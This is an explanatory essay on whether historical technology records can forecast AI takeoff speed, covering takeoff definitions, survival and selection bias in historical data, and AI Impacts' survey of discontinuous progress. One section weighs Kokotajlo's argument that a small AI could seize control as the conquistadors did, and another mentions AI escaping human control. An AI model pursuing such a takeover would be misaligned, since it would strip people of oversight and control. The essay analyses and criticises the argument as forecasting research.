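# Historical technology records as evidence for AI takeoff speed

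## Takeoff speed and the claims that history is asked to test

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having a significant effect on the world to having an overwhelming one, and takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. The speed matters because it determines how long people would have to notice a problem and act on it. Nobody has seen a takeoff, so forecasters who expect a fast one and those who expect a slow one both often argue from older technologies. They look at how suddenly chess programs improved, how long electric motors took to change factories, and how soon accidents followed a new machine and laws followed the accidents.

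The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), classified takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, points out that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened are mostly ambiguous. The length of a takeoff is hard to measure without a defined start and end, and later writers have defined these in quite different ways.

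### Capability, impact and jumps

People use "takeoff speed" for three different questions. One is how fast the abilities of AI systems improve, which is called capability takeoff. Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, measured it in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in the economy to AI that could readily automate all of them, with tasks weighted by economic value. This period starts when AI able to automate the first 20% exists, even if no firm ever uses it.

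Davidson gave about a 50% chance that going from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do 100% of them takes less than three years, a 25% chance that it takes less than one, and a 20% chance that it takes more than ten. These estimates assume that AI reaches 100% by 2100. He said the numbers were not robust, and they depend on the starting point. His chance of less than three years drops to about 30% for going from AI that can automate 20% of AI research to AI that can automate all of it. The chance is lower because he expects AI to take over AI research earlier than the rest of the economy, so AI is already speeding up its own development by the time it can do a fifth of all cognitive tasks.

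*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a different definition of takeoff, used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's takeoff period begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group estimates that this would take 1.5 years at full speed, meaning that a laboratory allocates its chips as usual and no regulation slows it. This estimate doesn't contradict Davidson's three years, because they cover different intervals.

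Impact takeoff is the speed at which AI's effects on the economy and society grow. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 to read it off world output, the total value of what the world produces. On his definition takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling in some four-year interval before the start of the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (Kokotajlo has run the same test on estimates of past output.)

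Christiano's slow takeoff includes several years of growth at about six times the world economy's recent rate, and it could easily count as moderate on Bostrom's scale. An economy that doubles in *n* years grows by 2^(1/*n*) − 1 a year, which is about 19% when *n* is four and 100% when *n* is one. The world economy has recently grown by roughly 3% a year, and at that rate it takes about 23 years to double.

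A capability takeoff can be fast while the impact takeoff is slow. Suppose AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks appears this year, and AI that could do all of them appears three years from now. Firms still have to buy it, rearrange their work around it and trust it. Davidson guesses that AI that does what its makers intend would take about ten years to go from actual use in 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, so the capability takeoff in this example would end before the impact takeoff was half done. His reasons are the usual delays in putting technology to work, resistance from workers and organisations that stand to lose, and caution about handing over decisions.

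Davidson held this view only weakly and also gave reasons for the opposite order. Laboratories might use their systems internally to speed up their own research, then release far better ones all at once. AI that had escaped human control would also not wait for customers to adopt it before acting.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) place a stage between the existence of a capability and measurable change in society, during which people build the capability into widely used products. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level, and they observe that a prediction of AGI by 2030 and a prediction of no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. They also explain that quick progress combined with slow spread worries some people because most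 of the change would happen inside laboratories, where outsiders can see very little of it.

The remaining question is whether growth is smooth or comes in jumps. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes a measure of progress well above its past trend. It measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. In computer chess, for instance, AI Impacts finds a jump of a little over five years in 2007.

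Smooth progress can still be fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. Davidson's estimates allow a fast takeoff without any jump. His best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times the effective compute (computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) of AI able to do 20% of them. He expected effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year during takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. Closing the gap would take 5.7 years at the lower rate and two years at the higher one. If the gap is only tenfold, which he thought a comparison of chimpanzee and human brains might suggest, it would take about seventeen months or six months at the same rates.

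### World output as a measure

Gradual technical progress can also produce a sudden jump in economic output. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a hypothetical economy in which the part driven by AI grows steadily from almost nothing. For years that part is too small to noticeably affect total output, and then it makes up most of it.

In a reply to the post, a reader began to calculate how steep the growth must be for this to happen. Assume AI can substitute perfectly for human labour, human output stays at 1, and AI output multiplies by *g* every year. If AI output is now *a*, total output doubles over the next year when 1 + *ga* = 2(1 + *a*), so *a* = 1/(*g* − 2).

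The reader took the case in which AI output triples every year. The ratio of AI output to human output, *a*, is then 1 when the first one-year doubling of total output starts. Four years earlier the ratio was 1/81, so total output has grown from 1.01 to 2 times human output. With ordinary human growth added, that is a full doubling in four years, so takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the one-year doubling starts when *a* is only 1/8, and total output rises by about an eighth over the preceding four years. Takeoff is then fast by the same definition, though AI output follows a smooth exponential in both cases. The dividing line between slow and fast takeoff is somewhere near tripling.

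Kokotajlo has a different objection to output, that it may move too late. Economic growth lags behind the AI abilities that cause it. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to change how things turn out. That point also lags behind the AI abilities that cause it, which may be different ones, and he sees no reason for the two lags to match. He thinks there is a good chance that the point of no return comes before the growth, possibly by years.

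Kokotajlo illustrates this with European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, while world output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth did not really pick up until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this example, rightly, since it is a single case and other people could find others. Christiano was not persuaded and, by Kokotajlo's account, still expects output to accelerate first, partly because AI products can go from development to use much faster than older products did.

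The objection seems strong against using output as a warning, but it is weaker against using output as a record of impact takeoff, which is what the figure measures.

### Five claims from history

Arguments from past technology to AI lean on five general claims.

| Claim | What it would imply for AI | What record could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Large jumps ahead of trend are rare | Slightly weaker systems will exist well before the transformative one | Performance series with frequent jumps worth ten or more years of earlier progress |
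| Technologies take decades to spread | AI's economic effects will trail its abilities by many years | Adoption records of important technologies that reached general productive use within a few years |
| Newer technologies spread faster | AI will spread faster than the internet or the smartphone did | Adoption lags that stay level or lengthen as invention dates get later |
| Harms become visible only after wide use | Small trials will reveal little about AI's worst effects | Accident records with serious harm during testing or among the first users |
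| Rules arrive after harms | Binding AI rules will come only after damage | Histories in which governments or inventors restrained a technology before it hurt anyone |

AI Impacts thinks that jumps in technological progress are rare. The group has found no argument strong enough to raise the probability of a large discontinuity in AI above the "extremely low base rate for all technologies", though it calls the question open. Even if jumps are rare, progress could still be fast without being discontinuous.

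The best-known case for slow spread is *AI as Normal Technology*, in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that transformative effects will take decades. They separate invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a journal of scholarly reviews, gives a legal example: a new language model is an invention, a better legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and the tool's widespread adoption by law firms is diffusion. In slides with the same title, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and a later adaptation of habits and organisations. Each stage has its own delays, so a quick succession of inventions need not shorten the later stages.

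Sarma and colleagues report that productivity gains across US manufacturing followed the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. They doubt that AI must repeat this delay, because software reaches users over networks that already exist, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. But opening an account is a very different kind of adoption from rebuilding a factory, and much of the disagreement about speed seems to come from comparing the two.

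*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) is a typical statement of the claim that newer technologies spread faster. It ranks personal computers as slowest, then the internet, then smartphones, with AI the "fastest in history". All four cases are successful information technologies. Any such ranking can also mislead because recent technologies that are spreading slowly have not finished doing so, and therefore tend to be missing from the list.

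New technologies can spread slowly even if each spreads faster than the last. If the first generation of a technology took 80 years to spread and each later generation took half as long as the one before, the third would still take 20 years.

The claims about harms and rules concern how people respond, so the split between capability and impact matters in practice. In the earlier example, capability takes three years and use takes ten. If governments need five years to write a rule, it would arrive partway through the job losses, which grow with use, but two years after the end of the capability takeoff for a danger that comes with the capability itself. Sarma and colleagues make a related point when they advise tying safety and security measures to capability, because dangerous capabilities can matter before wide deployment.

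The wording of the claims also affects how easily historical records can refute them. One clear case of grave harm in a trial refutes the claim that such harm comes "only after wide use." Individual examples can't refute a claim that early harm is "rare," because measuring how often it happens also requires counting the cases without it.

### Reference classes and base rates

Before counting past cases, a forecaster must decide which ones are similar enough to AI to predict from. These cases form the reference class, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurs among them. Someone who knew nothing else about AI would start from the base rate and adjust as they learned more.

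Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 out of 100 past technologies jumped far ahead of trend, a base rate of 10%. Suppose also that five of the hundred depended on a physical threshold, as a nuclear chain reaction does, and that four of those five jumped. Anyone who compares AI only with those five gets a base rate of 80% from the same history. The five may resemble AI more closely, but such a small sample leaves the true rate much less certain. The 95% confidence interval is about 28% to 99% for the five, compared with 5% to 18% for the full hundred.

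AI Impacts excludes from its base rate the moment when a measure first rises above zero. For example, the number of Xootr scooters went from zero to one on the first day of production, which would be infinitely many years of progress in a single step by the group's measure of jump size. Every measure that starts at zero and later rises has such a moment, so all first appearances are large jumps, even though such jumps are rare in measures already in progress.

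AI Impacts argues that even if AGI would be the first of its kind, an important new ability would also show up in some older and broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and that jumps in such measures are rare. That seems a reasonable default, although the group concedes that it may not have looked properly at very broad measures.

Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the boundary of the reference class. In *AGI is not a milestone* they deny that any capability threshold has special significance or would bring immediate effects, and they complain that comparing AGI to nuclear weapons reliably produces wrong predictions. Nobody can yet score most of those predictions, so the complaint partly assumes the reference class they prefer. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that they jump from "impacts arrive gradually" to continuity with past technologies, and from there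 to AI being normal. Gradual early effects are only one shared feature, and technologies that share it can still differ in other ways.

A forecaster can limit the problems that come from the choice of reference class by fixing the class before looking at the outcomes, selecting cases that share the mechanism thought to produce those outcomes, and showing how the answer changes under other choices. These steps don't correct for an unrepresentative sample. The confidence intervals above assume that the cases were drawn at random from their class, but historical cases rarely are, because they are included only if someone recorded the figures and someone else thought the technology worth studying.

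## How selection distorts a historical record

Before a historical case can be counted, someone has to record the event, the document has to survive, a researcher has to find it, and someone has to choose the case for study. If sudden jumps get through these steps more often than slow improvements, jumps will look more common than they were. Collecting more cases that went through the same steps doesn't correct this. Losses don't distort a base rate if every kind of case is equally likely to be lost.

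This error is called selection bias. When it arises because some cases or documents lasted and others did not, it is called survival bias.

### Events and the records of them

A chart of the best computing machine in each year includes only machines that someone paid for and finished, so it leaves out designs that nobody built. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s but never built it, and people first built working general-purpose computers in the 1940s. The chart can stay low for a century while a design for a much better machine goes unbuilt, then rise steeply once somebody builds one. The rise in performance is real, but it makes the growth of the underlying knowledge look more sudden than it was.

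Many events go unrecorded. Historians often count inventions by counting patents, which leaves out every invention that was never patented. Petra Moser's *Why Don't Inventors Patent?* (2007) covers 7,219 British and American innovations from four world's fairs between 1851 and 1915, which included inventions with and without patents. In 1851, inventors had patented only 11% of the British exhibits and 15% of the American ones. Moser's *Innovation without Patents* (2012) uses an enlarged collection of more than 8,000 innovations, in which again only 11% of the British exhibits of 1851 had patents.

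The gaps are much larger in some industries than in others. British inventors patented 5% of their chemical exhibits and 30% of their manufacturing machinery. For American inventors, the figures were zero and 40%. Moser attributes the difference to secrecy. A competitor could take a machine apart to see how it worked, as Isaac Singer did with a rival's sewing machine in only 11 days. Nobody in 1851 could work out how a dye was made by analyzing it, so chemists kept their recipes secret. If British chemists and machine makers had produced equal numbers of innovations, the patent records would contain six machines for every chemical.

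Patenting habits also changed over time, which can make patent records show a jump in invention that didn't happen. None of the American chemical exhibits of 1851 had a patent, but 16% did in 1893 and 18% in 1915. Moser attributes this to better chemical analysis, helped by the publication of the periodic table in 1869, which made products easier to copy and secrecy less safe. If American chemists had made 100 innovations every year, their patents would still have risen from none in 1851 to 16 in 1893, which would look like the start of a new industry. A law can have the opposite effect. The British government excluded chemicals from patenting between 1919 and 1949, so a historian who relied on patents would see chemical invention stop for thirty years.

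World's fair records are also selective, since they include only inventions that their inventors wanted to show in public. Historians also can't simply apply a correction from one country to another, because patent laws affect what people invent as well as what they write down. *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?*, which uses catalogues from two of the fairs, found that inventors in countries without patent laws concentrated on industries where secrecy worked well, such as food processing and scientific instruments.

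### The planes that came back

The standard illustration of survival bias comes from the Second World War. In the popular story, American commanders wanted to armour their bombers where returning planes had the most holes. The statistician Abraham Wald told them to armour the parts with the fewest holes, because planes hit there had not come back.

In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, the mathematician Bill Casselman checks this story against the documents. He explains that Wald's memoranda are highly technical and don't recommend putting armour anywhere. The best support for the story is a later note by Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis, who recalled that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits.

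The memoranda survived by luck. Around 1980, Wallis found a box of papers from the wartime research group while moving house. He gave it to Phil DePoy of the Center for Naval Analyses, who decided that most of the papers weren't worth preserving and saved only Wald's memoranda. When people sort old papers this way, a prominent person's work is more likely to survive, and later historians will tend to give that person too much credit.

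Wald's method depended on information that did not come from the surviving planes. *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980) used the number of planes sent out and the number that returned with no hits, one hit, two hits and so on. Wald knew only how many planes were lost. He assumed that enemy fire caused every loss and, in the simplest case, that each hit was equally dangerous.

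Let *q* be the chance that a plane survives a single hit, and *a*ᵢ the share of all planes that returned with *i* hits. A plane survives *i* hits with probability *q*ⁱ, so the planes that returned with *i* hits stand for a larger group, *a*ᵢ/*q*ⁱ, that would have received *i* hits if no hit had been fatal. Added together, these groups must equal the share of planes that were hit at all:

*a*₁/*q* + *a*₂/*q*² + *a*₃/*q*³ + … = 1 − *a*₀

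In one of Wald's hypothetical examples, 400 planes leave and 359 return. Of the returning planes, 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four. Solving the equation gives *q* = 0.85, so each hit has a 15% chance of bringing a plane down.

Wald then compared parts of the plane. The engines make up 26.9% of the surface in his example but have only 19.3% of the holes on returning planes. Multiplying the overall chance of surviving a hit, 0.85, by 0.193/0.269 gives a 61% chance of surviving a hit on the engines. The same calculation gives 95% for the fuselage, which has 34.6% of the surface and 38.6% of the holes. A hit on the engines is therefore about eight times as likely to down the plane as a hit on the fuselage.

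The calculation depends on Wald's assumption that bullets strike each part in proportion to its area. He showed that the returning planes alone could not establish how hits were distributed. If a plane has two areas and every hole on the returning planes is in one of them, the survivors look the same whether the enemy never hits the other area or every hit there is fatal. Wald suggested working out the pattern of hits from how the guns scatter their fire, or firing dummy bullets at a plane and recording where they land, but historians of technology rarely have an equivalent of that test.

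With weaker assumptions, Wald could give only a range. In another example, he assumed that each hit reduced the chance of surviving the next by between 10% and 20%. He then calculated that the chance of surviving one hit was between 84% and 97%, and the chance of surviving five was between 9% and 15%.

### Finding and choosing cases

A document can survive without any researcher knowing about it. *Forgotten Books* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2022), a study of medieval stories about knights and heroes, distinguishes destroyed manuscripts from those that nobody has found yet, for instance because of poor cataloguing. Bookbinders cut up old parchment to strengthen the spines of new books, and a piece of one medieval manuscript ended up stiffening a bishop's mitre. A researcher working from library catalogues will find the intact and expensive volumes first, so the sample will be biased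 towards what wealthy owners thought worth keeping.

Even among known cases, people prefer to study successes. Everett Rogers, the sociologist who wrote *Diffusion of Innovations*, called this preference in his own field pro-innovation bias. The University of Pennsylvania's *Critiques* describes it as the assumption that everyone in the target group will adopt an innovation and that nobody will reinvent or reject it. One reason for the bias, according to Rogers, is that a successful innovation leaves adopters whom researchers can interview years later, while a failed one leaves very little to study. His book includes failures, such as a campaign to persuade Peruvian villagers to boil their drinking water, but failures are much rarer in the literature than successes. Average adoption times calculated from that literature will tend to be too short, because innovations that nobody adopted have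 no adoption time to include.

The historian David Edgerton argued in *The Shock of the Old* that most histories of technology are really histories of invention, which cover new things when they first appear and neglect what people were using at the time. The German army, for example, still relied heavily on horses in the Second World War, by which time a history of invention would be describing tanks and rockets. Readers of such histories will think new technologies replaced old ones sooner and more completely than they did.

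Choosing cases for their outcome is an even bigger problem when the researcher wants to count that outcome. AI Impacts, for example, found many of its candidates for sudden jumps by asking people for suggestions. This is a sensible way to find jumps, but the share of suggested cases that turn out to be jumps can't be used as a base rate for technology in general.

### Correcting the share of jumps

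Suppose 100 out of 1,000 technologies jumped far ahead of trend. Jumps attract attention, so records survive for 80% of the technologies that jumped but only 20% of the rest. Jumps would then appear in about 31% of the surviving records, although only 10% of the technologies jumped.

| | Jumped | Did not jump | Total | Share that jumped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All technologies | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |
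| Those with surviving records | 80 | 180 | 260 | 31% |

A historian who counted every surviving case without a single mistake would still report three times the true rate. The correction is simple. Let *p* be the share of jumps among the surviving cases, and let *r* be the survival rate of jumps divided by the survival rate of everything else. Then

true share = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*)

In the example, *p* is 80/260 and *r* is 80%/20%, or 4. The formula gives 10%. Only the ratio of the two survival rates matters. If records survived for 8% of jumps and 2% of other technologies, the historian would have a tenth as many cases but would still get the same wrong answer.

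Nobody observes *r*. Measuring it directly would require knowing how many jumps left no record, and with that number, the formula would be unnecessary.

Outside evidence sometimes gives a rough value for *r*. Book historians have compared medieval library catalogues with the books that still exist. Kestemont and colleagues cite estimates from the Holy Roman Empire that about 7% of ordinary manuscripts and about 20% of expensive ones survive, which makes *r* nearly three. If one manuscript in ten had been expensive, expensive manuscripts would make up about 24% of the survivors. These rates are uncertain because the catalogues come from well-protected collections and their compilers often left out the cheaper books.

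A historian can usually defend only a range for *r*. If it seems safe to assume that jumps were between one and ten times as likely to survive as other cases, an observed share of 31% means a true share between 4% and 31%. If the historian knows that there were 1,000 technologies but assumes nothing about survival, any number of the 740 lost cases could have been jumps, so the true share is between 8% and 82%.

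Small biases at several filters multiply. If jumps are one and a half times as likely as other cases to pass each of four filters (recording, survival, finding and choosing), they are about five times as likely to pass all four. A true share of 10% then looks like 36%.

Knowing the direction of a bias is useful even when its size is unknown. If jumps survive in the record at least as well as other cases, their observed share is an upper limit on their true share. Finding few jumps in such a record then supports the claim that jumps are rare, even without a correction for the bias. A record with this bias would be poor evidence that jumps are common, because it may overstate their share.

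### Why first mentions come late

Lost documents also distort dates. The first surviving mention of a technology almost always comes after its first use, because the few early users leave few documents. Once the technology is common, so many documents mention it that some are almost certain to survive. The spread therefore appears to start too late but end at about the right time, which makes it look more sudden than it was.

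Suppose one document mentions a new technique in its first decade, two in the second, four in the third, and so on, doubling each decade until the technique is in general use in the eighth. Each document has a 5% chance of surviving. The first three decades produce seven documents, and the chance that all seven are lost is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. The chance that at least one document survives passes one half in the fourth decade. A historian would typically date the technique from that decade and conclude that it spread in five decades rather than eight.

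A historical record can date work too late, as it does with Wald's own. He wrote his memoranda around 1943, but the Center for Naval Analyses didn't publish them until 1980, so dating the method by its publication would place it about 37 years too late.

The same losses can make other measures look slower. An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a country. If a patent fixes the date of the invention but the first local users left no trace, the lag will look too long, even though the spread after that date looks too short. Losses can also scatter the dates of things that happened together. Ten countries that took up a technique in the same decade may have first surviving mentions spread over half a century, which would look like gradual diffusion from one country to the next. (Truncation, the loss of slow cases because observation stopped too early,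 is a separate problem that mostly affects recent technologies.)

### Estimating what is missing

Ecologists have a related problem, since a survey of a forest never records every species. They estimate how many they missed from the species they barely saw. If many species turned up only once, the survey probably missed many more, but if nearly every species turned up several times, it has probably found most of them.

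The usual formula, Chao1, estimates the number of unseen species as

*f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

where *f*₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and *f*₂ the number seen exactly twice. (The full version also multiplies by (*n* − 1)/*n*, where *n* is the number of sightings, which makes almost no difference in a large sample.)

To see why it works, suppose that every species is equally easy to find and that the survey records each one *m* times on average, at random. Under the Poisson distribution, the chance of missing a species is e⁻ᵐ, the chance of seeing it once is *m*e⁻ᵐ, and the chance of seeing it twice is *m*²e⁻ᵐ/2. Squaring the chance of one sighting and dividing by twice the chance of two gives e⁻ᵐ, the chance of missing the species. This calculation doesn't require knowing *m*, because it cancels out.

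Mike Kestemont and his team applied this to medieval fiction in six languages. As he explains in the University of Antwerp's *How much medieval literature did we lose?*, they treated each work as a species and each surviving manuscript as a sighting. They counted 799 surviving works in 3,648 manuscripts. Of these works, 326 survive in one manuscript and 143 in two, so the estimated number of lost works is 326²/(2 × 143), or about 372. That puts the original total at about 1,170 works, of which 68% survive.

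Survival rates differ greatly between languages. English has 69 surviving works, 42 of them in a single manuscript and eight in two. The formula gives about 110 lost works, so an estimated 39% survive. German has 128 surviving works, 36 of them in one manuscript and 19 in two, and an estimated 79% survive. Kestemont and colleagues suggest that part of the difference came from how evenly people had copied the works. French literature was large, but many of its works existed in very few copies, so losing a few manuscripts could mean losing a work entirely.

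The team also used an extension of the method to estimate that about 40,600 manuscripts once existed, of which 9% survive. Book historians had used a completely different method, based on library catalogues, and reached a similar figure of 7%. This agreement is the best reason to take the team's method seriously.

The method assumes that manuscripts survive and turn up independently of one another, and that scholars assign each one to the right work. Works don't have to be equally likely to survive, but when their chances differ, the formula generally underestimates the number lost, because the works most likely to vanish are poorly represented among those found in only one or two manuscripts. The figure of 372 lost works is therefore a minimum, and the 68% survival rate is a maximum. The estimate doesn't cover stories that people only ever told aloud.

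In principle the formula could supply the missing survival rates for technologies. In the example of 260 surviving technologies, if 20 of the 80 that jumped are known from one document and 10 from two, the formula gives an estimate of 20 lost jumps. If 120 of the 180 others are known from one document and 10 from two, it gives 720 lost cases. Adding the lost cases back gives 100 jumps among 1,000 technologies, which is the true rate.

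This would be much harder to do for real technologies. A single document may show that a machine existed, but it takes a series of measurements to tell whether the machine was a jump, so many of the cases that matter most to the formula could not go in either column. Histories of technology also copy from each other. If three books repeat one lost letter, counting them as three sightings instead of one makes the record look more complete than it is. Both estimates are also minimums, so the share calculated from them can be too high or too low.

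### Small forces that conquered empires

Selection matters most when an argument rests on a few famous cases. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) used three conquests to argue that a small AI could take over the world without being far ahead of everyone else. Takeover means gaining control, which is different from takeoff, but the argument affects how much safety people can expect from a slow takeoff. Kokotajlo thinks an AI only somewhat better than its rivals might still win in a slow takeoff, in a world already full of other AI systems that humans control.

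Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and had conquered the Aztec capital by 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513. Kokotajlo argues that their weapons were better, but not overwhelmingly so, and that they won because experience had made them skilled at strategy and diplomacy. All three found local allies, and Cortés and Pizarro each took an emperor hostage.

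Kokotajlo rejects the charge that he picked convenient cases. He says that three such conquests from one small region in one period are unlikely to be a coincidence, and that dozens of lesser conquerors followed them. He also denies that there were many failures for each success. The Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and both fell. The Portuguese had no region comparable to the Indian Ocean where they could have failed.

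However, he doesn't count how many conquests were attempted. In the interview *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says that he already knew of Cortés and Pizarro, "probably the most extreme examples", and found Afonso after 20 minutes of searching online. He had predicted that a third case would exist, so finding one is some evidence for his view. But a search for successful conquerors will find them no matter how many others failed.

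Several such expeditions did fail. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men inland from the coast of Florida in 1528, and only four of them eventually reached Mexico. Hernando de Soto had fought under Pizarro in Peru, so he had the kind of experience that Kokotajlo thinks was decisive, but he died in 1542 after three years in North America without making a lasting conquest. Afonso failed to take the port of Aden in 1513, the year by which Kokotajlo considers Afonso's plan complete.

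These failures lower the estimated chance that the next attempt will succeed. Three successes in ten attempts would be a 30% success rate, while three in sixty would be 5%. The claim that such conquests are "occasionally possible" still holds, since one true case is enough to support it. The three successes also aren't independent, because Pizarro probably learned from Cortés, as Kokotajlo himself says.

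He could fairly reply that Florida was not an empire and that only attacks on empires belong in the reference class. That restriction would raise the success rate, but it would also change the lesson. Small forces may have done well against empires because an empire has a ruler to capture and resentful subjects to recruit. If so, the precedents would apply to AI only where power is similarly concentrated.

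Timing may have been another filter. Smallpox struck Mexico before the final siege of the Aztec capital, and the Incas were suffering a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption" when readers pressed him on disease, but removed the limit after reading three long histories. His best evidence for removing it is Afonso, who won without help from plague or civil war.

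Who wrote the sources matters more for explaining the conquests than for establishing that they happened. Much of what historians know about Cortés's plans comes from his own letters to the Spanish king. He had gone to Mexico illegally and needed the king's approval, so he had good reason to present the victory as the work of a few brave Spaniards under a brilliant commander. Pizarro's secretary wrote one of the main accounts of the capture of the Inca emperor, and Afonso reported on his own campaigns to the king of Portugal. We would expect these writers to exaggerate the conquerors' skill in strategy and diplomacy.

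The conquistadors had most reason to play down the role of their local allies. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors at the final assault, so the Spaniards made up about 1% of the army. The Tlaxcalans, his most important allies, gave themselves a much larger part in their accounts, but they also had a motive, since they wanted privileges from the Spanish crown. Still, two empires fell within a few years of a small force's arrival, and bias in the accounts can't explain that away. The sources leave unclear whether the newcomers won mainly through their own abilities or because they arrived when a large local coalition was ready to fight.

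A list of every armed Spanish and Portuguese expedition of the period, with each one's size, target and outcome, would strengthen the argument more than a fourth famous conquest would.

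## Performance and output series and the frequency of sudden jumps

Estimating a base rate for sudden jumps in technology requires many records of past performance and one rule for measuring all of them. The main attempt to supply both is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept extending until 2020. Several of the investigation's methodological choices change the resulting rate.

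### How to measure a jump

The group began by gathering about ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have jumped. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that these came from acquaintances, questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty for good candidates, and Google Images searches for graphs with abrupt rises. *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* (2020) lists around fifty suggestions that the researchers never fully investigated.

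The researchers then had to decide what to measure. A new cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seeds, could change how much cotton a worker cleans in a day, what the cleaning costs, or how many workers get hurt. The researchers preferred measures that looked likely to contain a jump and for which they could find data. They skipped measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

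At each point in a series, the researchers estimated how fast the measure had been improving up to then. They assumed linear or exponential progress unless the data clearly had another shape, and they used the average rate between two earlier points instead of fitting a line through all of them. They switched to a faster trend only after two fast steps in a row, so a single jump didn't immediately raise the expected rate of progress.

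On a linear trend, the size of a jump in years is

(new value − last value) / (earlier gain per year) − (years since the last value)

In the group's example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and five years have passed, so this is a 95-year jump. If the measure had instead been growing exponentially, by one part in 300 each year, it would have taken about 86 years to reach 800, and the jump would be 81 years.

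The formula subtracts the years that passed, so a measure that stays flat for a century and then jumps back to its previous trend scores zero.

AI Impacts recorded every jump of more than ten years and called those of at least a hundred years "large". A researcher then judged whether each one clearly departed from an established trend, and the group called those that did "robust". This judgment is subjective, but some such filter is necessary because a sparse or noisy series can produce an enormous jump that means very little.

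### Ten events worth more than a century

By April 2020 AI Impacts had examined 38 series in about 21 areas of technology. It counted 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, in 20 of the series. Only 14 jumps were both large and robust. These occurred in 12 series (32%) and came from ten events, because one event can cause a jump in several measures.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
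| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
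| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Some of these sizes depend on small details of the measure. The telegraph series, for example, uses a 140-character message. Katja Grace (2020), who reported the results for the project, notes that the first cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. A ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words, so a series for long messages would have no jump in 1858.

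The transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Planes improved for sixteen years after the Wright brothers' first flight, but none could set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly roughly 1,600 miles nonstop. By then planes were about four times as fast as the best liners. Grace calculates that if the Wrights' plane had been able to cross the ocean in 1903 at its top speed of 30 miles an hour, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships.

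The missile had to cross a similar threshold. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must travel at around 7,000 knots to make even the shortest Atlantic crossing, far faster than any plane of the 1950s. Grace points out that anyone who had been following the range of rockets could have predicted the jump.

Other events on the list had different causes. The Germans built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians and gave up accuracy and explosive power to get the range, so a gun that fired as high may have been possible for years before anyone wanted one. Nuclear weapons used a newly discovered source of energy. Over a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from about half the strength of TNT to about twice its strength, and the first nuclear weapons had around 4,500 times its strength. A forecaster who expects AI to jump because of a threshold therefore has very few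 relevant cases, mainly the flight and the missile.

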